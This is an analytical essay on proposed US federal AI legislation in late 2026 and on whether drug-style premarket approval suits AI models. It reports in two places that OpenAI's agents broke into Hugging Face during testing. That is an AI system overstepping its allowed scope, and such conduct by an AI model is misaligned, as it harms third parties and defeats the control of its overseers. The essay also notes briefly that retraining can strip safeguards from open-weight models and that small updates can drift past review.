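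Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November she published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She had not published bill text by late November. Protecting stricter state laws would remove a main reason for industry and Republicans to support the bill.

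### After the November elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Candidates of both parties now have an electoral reason to be seen acting on these issues, although a voter who is concerned about a data centre's electricity use does not necessarily support testing models.

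None of the bills was close to passing. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The American AI Security Act was before the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, and the Sanders and Lieu bills were also in committee. Lieu wanted a vote on his bill before the Congress ended. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

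The Senate negotiations will change as well, because Thune will no longer control the Senate's agenda and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill, whether it should override state laws, or whether the Senate needed a new committee to handle the subject.

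Democrats also cannot legislate alone. With 56 senators, they need four Republicans to end a filibuster. President Trump has rejected new federal rules and could veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans have sponsored compulsory review, but a bill with enough support to override a veto would probably look more like the original FRONTIER Act than Sanders's proposal for a licensing department.

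## Which lessons carry over to AI models

The 60-day deadline in the American AI Security Act is one of many ideas that AI policy has borrowed from drug regulation. Four studies that predate the 2026 bills examined how well such ideas suit AI models. They disagree mainly about the stage at which a regulator should be able to stop a model, and about whether anyone yet knows enough to use that power well.

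### Where to put the gate

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed requiring approval for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, just before wide release. They interviewed 20 experts and compared these models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, arguing that the models are at least as complex, are more novel, and could do as much harm. A fault in one model can also spread to every product built on it, so a regulator that waits to examine the products may be too late.

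Under the proposal, a developer would notify the regulator of a large training run, document its data and let outsiders audit the model. It would then have to convince the regulator that the model was safe enough to release. Regulators in fields such as health and energy would separately approve high-risk uses. After release, developers would report incidents and near misses, and would have to restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful.

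Approval works for drugs and devices because people agree on how those products become dangerous. Stein and Dunlop conceded that there was no such agreement about foundation models, which is the most serious difficulty in applying approval to them. They suggested starting with light approval requirements and strict transparency, then setting firmer thresholds as tests improved. Until then, a developer would have to prove its model safe without knowing what counted as proof, and the regulator would struggle to justify a refusal.

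The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. A regulator needs a definite claim to test, and developers of general-purpose models make few. A program meant to detect pneumonia on X-rays, for example, is much easier to judge than the model underneath it. The institute therefore thought that FDA-style approval would work best for particular applications, while the developer of the underlying model would at least have to document it and its training data. For the model itself, the institute thought that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk might be a better guide.

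The AI Now Institute also wanted developers to show that their products worked, because nobody can weigh a risk against an unmeasured benefit. It took no position on whether the United States needed a new agency. The main weakness of concentrating on applications is that some of the worst risks arise outside them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when there was no customer and no application to approve.

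*Certified Safe*, Salvador's proposal, would require the first approval much earlier. It assumes that a model goes through much the same stages as an airliner, from design to prototype to tests, and that only the few largest models need review. It also treats a finished model as dangerous before release, because a foreign state could steal its weights.

A company planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would first need permission from a new federal agency. It would have to describe the model, predict how its abilities would develop during training, and show that its security was adequate. During training, the agency would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The company would then run the experiments. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of them, ideally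 without saying in advance which ones. A company that passed would get a document stating how it could deploy the model, and any other deployment would be illegal.

The list of requirements is the weakest part of this plan. Aviation officials have published guidance on matters as specific as the floor markings that lead passengers to an emergency exit. It is much harder to write an equally specific requirement that keeps a model from helping anyone start an epidemic, and a model could meet every requirement on an incomplete list and still be unsafe. *Certified Safe* itself describes demonstrating safety as perhaps the most troubling problem it faces.

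*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asked whether the conditions for pre-deployment approval of AI models existed. It explained that drug approval combines compulsory testing with a veto, and that each makes the other more effective. A company runs expensive trials because the regulator can refuse its drug, and the trials give the regulator evidence for its decision. A company with more drugs in development also has a reason to behave well, because it will soon need the same regulator to approve the next one. That incentive should carry over to AI, since the leading developers also have more models in development.

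But the regulator also has to know what the product is and who makes it, confirm that the tests are taking place, and detect companies that develop products in secret. Carpenter and Ezell thought the greatest obstacles for AI were enforcing the rules and measuring the risks. They concluded that the conditions for effective approval might not exist yet but that policy could help create them, and they recommended learning from lighter rules. The strongest objection, which they raised themselves, is that a catastrophe could happen while officials are still learning.

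### What has changed since 2024

*Certified Safe* assumed that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years, which would leave time for five phases of review. In 2026 OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The second model may have been closer to an update than a new generation, but a regulator would have needed to decide that quickly.

No existing model reached the 10²⁶ threshold when *Certified Safe* adopted it from President Biden's executive order. The AI Now Institute criticised the order's threshold for that reason. Leading developers now have to comply with a California law that uses the same threshold.

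Several measures that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted alongside its proposed approval requirement, such as incident reports and recalls, are now law in Europe, but no legislature has enacted the approval requirement itself.

The reasons for checking models before release have also become stronger. *Certified Safe* justified its early gate largely by the danger of theft. The intrusion at Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model could do damage without anyone stealing it.

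The testing problem has changed less. Carpenter and Ezell objected in 2024 that FDA-style approval of AI lacked reliable tests, and the Institute for Security and Technology made much the same objection to OpenAI's proposals in 2026.

### How medicines and AI compare

Review of medicines, whether voluntary or compulsory, benefited from eight conditions, though some of them never fully held even for medicines.

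Drug reviewers have accepted tests for many kinds of harm. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have studied liver damage for decades and can use data from large numbers of patients to estimate the risk. Researchers knew less around 1960, when hardly anyone was looking for damage to the foetus, and their knowledge grew alongside regulation. AI testers in 2026 can count how often a model attacks a simulated target, as the British did with GPT-6 Astra, but there is no agreement on what rate should keep a model off the market.

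AI testers also tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The most important difference between medicines and AI is that AI has no accepted test, but review is still possible. Dunlop's drugs committee could ask whether a company had tested a drug enough, which is easier to answer than whether the drug was safe. An AI reviewer could ask the same question about a model today.

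A medicine also stays much the same after release. Companies sometimes changed a formulation or promoted a drug for a new purpose, but doctors could usually assume that this year's tablets contained the same drug as last year's. Regulators could therefore combine reports from thousands of patients. A developer can retrain an AI model after release, and customers can adapt it or connect it to new tools, so a report about one version may be of little use in judging another.

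Most harm from medicines begins after they go on sale. Clinical trials are the exception, so British reviewers examined a drug before its first trial as well as before its launch. A drug that fails in development can usually be shelved without hurting anyone. The same is no longer true of AI, because an agent can cause harm outside the laboratory while its developer is still testing it.

Both industries have had few enough major suppliers for officials to deal with them individually. Two trade associations could speak for most British drug companies, and CAISI has agreements with five leading American AI developers. The rising cost of training the largest models helps keep that number low, while more efficient training tends to raise it. According to *Certified Safe*, the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion could outperform it. A scheme limited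 to the biggest developers could therefore miss smaller companies that reach the same capability a few years later.

Stricter review may reduce the number of suppliers. A series of clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that similar costs in AI could protect large companies from competition. It suggested lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users. That would help new developers, but a model with few users can still be dangerous.

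National regulators also find it easier to deal with domestic suppliers. Even a foreign drug company needs local distributors, and the FDA can have border officials detain a suspect product, but customs officers cannot stop a download. Many leading AI developers are American, which helps American officials, while Britain depends mostly on companies based elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore thought that international agreement on rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging, because European countries used to have looser standards than the United States but gradually moved closer to American rules instead of undercutting them.

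Expert reviewers are scarcer in AI. The FDA employed around 18,000 people in 2022 and had a budget of $8 billion in 2023, which is 800 times CAISI's $10 million in 2026. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the FDA also regulates food and much else. Dunlop managed with a small staff and unpaid committee members, but he could draw on professors and hospital doctors who already knew how to judge a drug, whereas much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies that make them. Even the FDA has trouble finding independent advisers. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, about a quarter of the FDA's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period.

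After a drug goes on sale, doctors can report suspected reactions, and they usually know what the patient has taken. Companies are less reliable about doing the follow-up research they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research. AI has no equivalent of the prescribing doctor. The AI Now Institute notes that employers, insurers and banks often use AI on people without their knowledge, so they may not realise what has harmed them. Europe and California now require developers to report serious incidents. A developer that runs a model on its own computers has an advantage over a drug company, because it can monitor how people use the model and switch it off.

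The last condition is a credible threat of legislation. British drug companies in 1963 had good reason to expect a statute. American AI developers have less reason to expect one, even after the November elections, because President Trump opposes new federal rules and can veto a bill. Developers that sell in Europe are already subject to a statute there, though it does not make them wait for approval.

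### Open weights, internal use and updates

Approval before release works best when release is a single event that somebody can reverse. Open-weight models do not meet that condition, because anyone can download their parameters, change them and remove the safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that hosting sites take down harmful models, but this would stop only new downloads from those sites. People who already have a copy could keep using it and pass it on.

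The decision to publish an open-weight model therefore matters most. *Certified Safe* suggests that testers try to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities with the methods its eventual users would have, including further training. A model that refuses to help with an attack could fail this test if a few days of retraining made it helpful. Researchers are trying to make models harder to modify for harmful purposes, but Carpenter and Ezell call it an open question how far this can solve the problem.

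Staged access would give reviewers more time. A developer could first offer a model to vetted researchers through its own computers, then to a larger group if they found no serious danger, and publish the weights last. Publishing them would still be irreversible. Strict review of open models would give companies a reason to keep their weights private, which would make it harder for independent scientists to study the models.

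A developer can avoid a release gate by using a model only inside the company, where it might write software or run experiments for months without any outsider having access to it. *Certified Safe* tries to address this by requiring permission before training starts and tests of the model's abilities at checkpoints during training. Officials may be able to detect the largest training runs because those runs need so much computing power. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a register of advanced chips to help regulators notice unreported runs.

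A company's use of a finished model on its own premises is harder to detect. *Certified Safe* recommends better protection for whistleblowers, since an employee may be the only person able to report covert use. Inspectors could also visit, though they would need to know what to look for.

Before training there is no model to test, so reviewers would mostly judge the developer's plans and security. This review could cover internal experiments that a review before release would miss. But the FDA learned from its software pilot that appraising a company cannot replace checks on its riskier products, so reviewing the developer makes more sense as an addition to testing each model.

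A regulator also has to decide when an updated model counts as a new product. *Certified Safe* proposes letting a developer retrain a released model to fix a safety problem without withdrawing it first. The developer would notify the regulator and, depending on the size of the change, repeat a representative sample of the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that developers document planned changes in advance, as makers of medical software do for the FDA, and that significant changes trigger further checks.

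Small changes can add up. The FDA lets some medical devices onto the market because they resemble an existing one, and the Ada Lovelace Institute describes how successive devices have drifted from the use the agency originally approved. The same could happen with an AI model. Suppose a regulator lets an update skip full review if it raises the model's success rate on a hacking test by no more than 3 percentage points. After ten such updates, a model that started at 10 per cent could reach 40 per cent without needing full review.

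The regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version it fully reviewed. That would not help if the model stayed the same but another company built software that let it do more. *Certified Safe* therefore also calls for periodic tests after release that use the most advanced methods available for improving a model's performance.

### Practice for a regulator or a reason to wait

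Supporters of voluntary review argue that it prepares officials for a later law. Carpenter and Ezell offer some historical support. American drug regulation began without premarket approval, and the FDA's later standards developed alongside pharmacology and clinical trials. They thought lighter rules for AI could similarly teach officials how to define a regulated model, test it and detect violations.

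The British and American institutes gained some testing experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and a new regulator would need people with that experience. *Certified Safe* lists better testing methods among its urgent recommendations because effective approval depends on them, no matter when a law might pass.

Critics reply that companies produce the most important evidence only when they have to. The AI Now Institute cites Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies' reluctance to run new tests for the EPA's nanomaterials programme supports her argument. Carpenter and Ezell partly agree, despite their interest in lighter rules. They say that a regulator's ability to write testing rules depends heavily on its power to refuse a product.

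Voluntary review may also reduce politicians' interest in passing a law. When the AI Now Institute began its study in early 2023, industry leaders and officials were calling for stronger standards. By July 2024, the institute thought mandatory review before release was a long way off. The White House commitments came between those dates, but they may not have caused the change. The institute pointed to a divided Congress, recent court decisions and investors who wanted less regulation.

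In Britain, the drugs committee passed on its methods to the licensing system, but the apparent success of the pesticides scheme helped to delay a law. Work on the drugs committee was also better preparation for regulating than current AI testing is, because members had to decide whether a drug should go ahead. CAISI's scientists do not have to make that decision about a model. Most of their recent evaluations are also unpublished, so outside researchers cannot check the methods or learn from the mistakes.

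The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making approval compulsory from the start. The regulator would at first ask mainly for transparency and exploratory evidence, then tighten its requirements as it learned from each application. This would give officials access to information that companies can withhold under a voluntary scheme. But officials would also be approving models before they could judge them well, and customers might reasonably assume that an approved model was safe. The two pharmacists who dissented from Britain's voluntary drugs scheme in 1963 had feared a similar false reassurance, though they expected a statute to prevent it.
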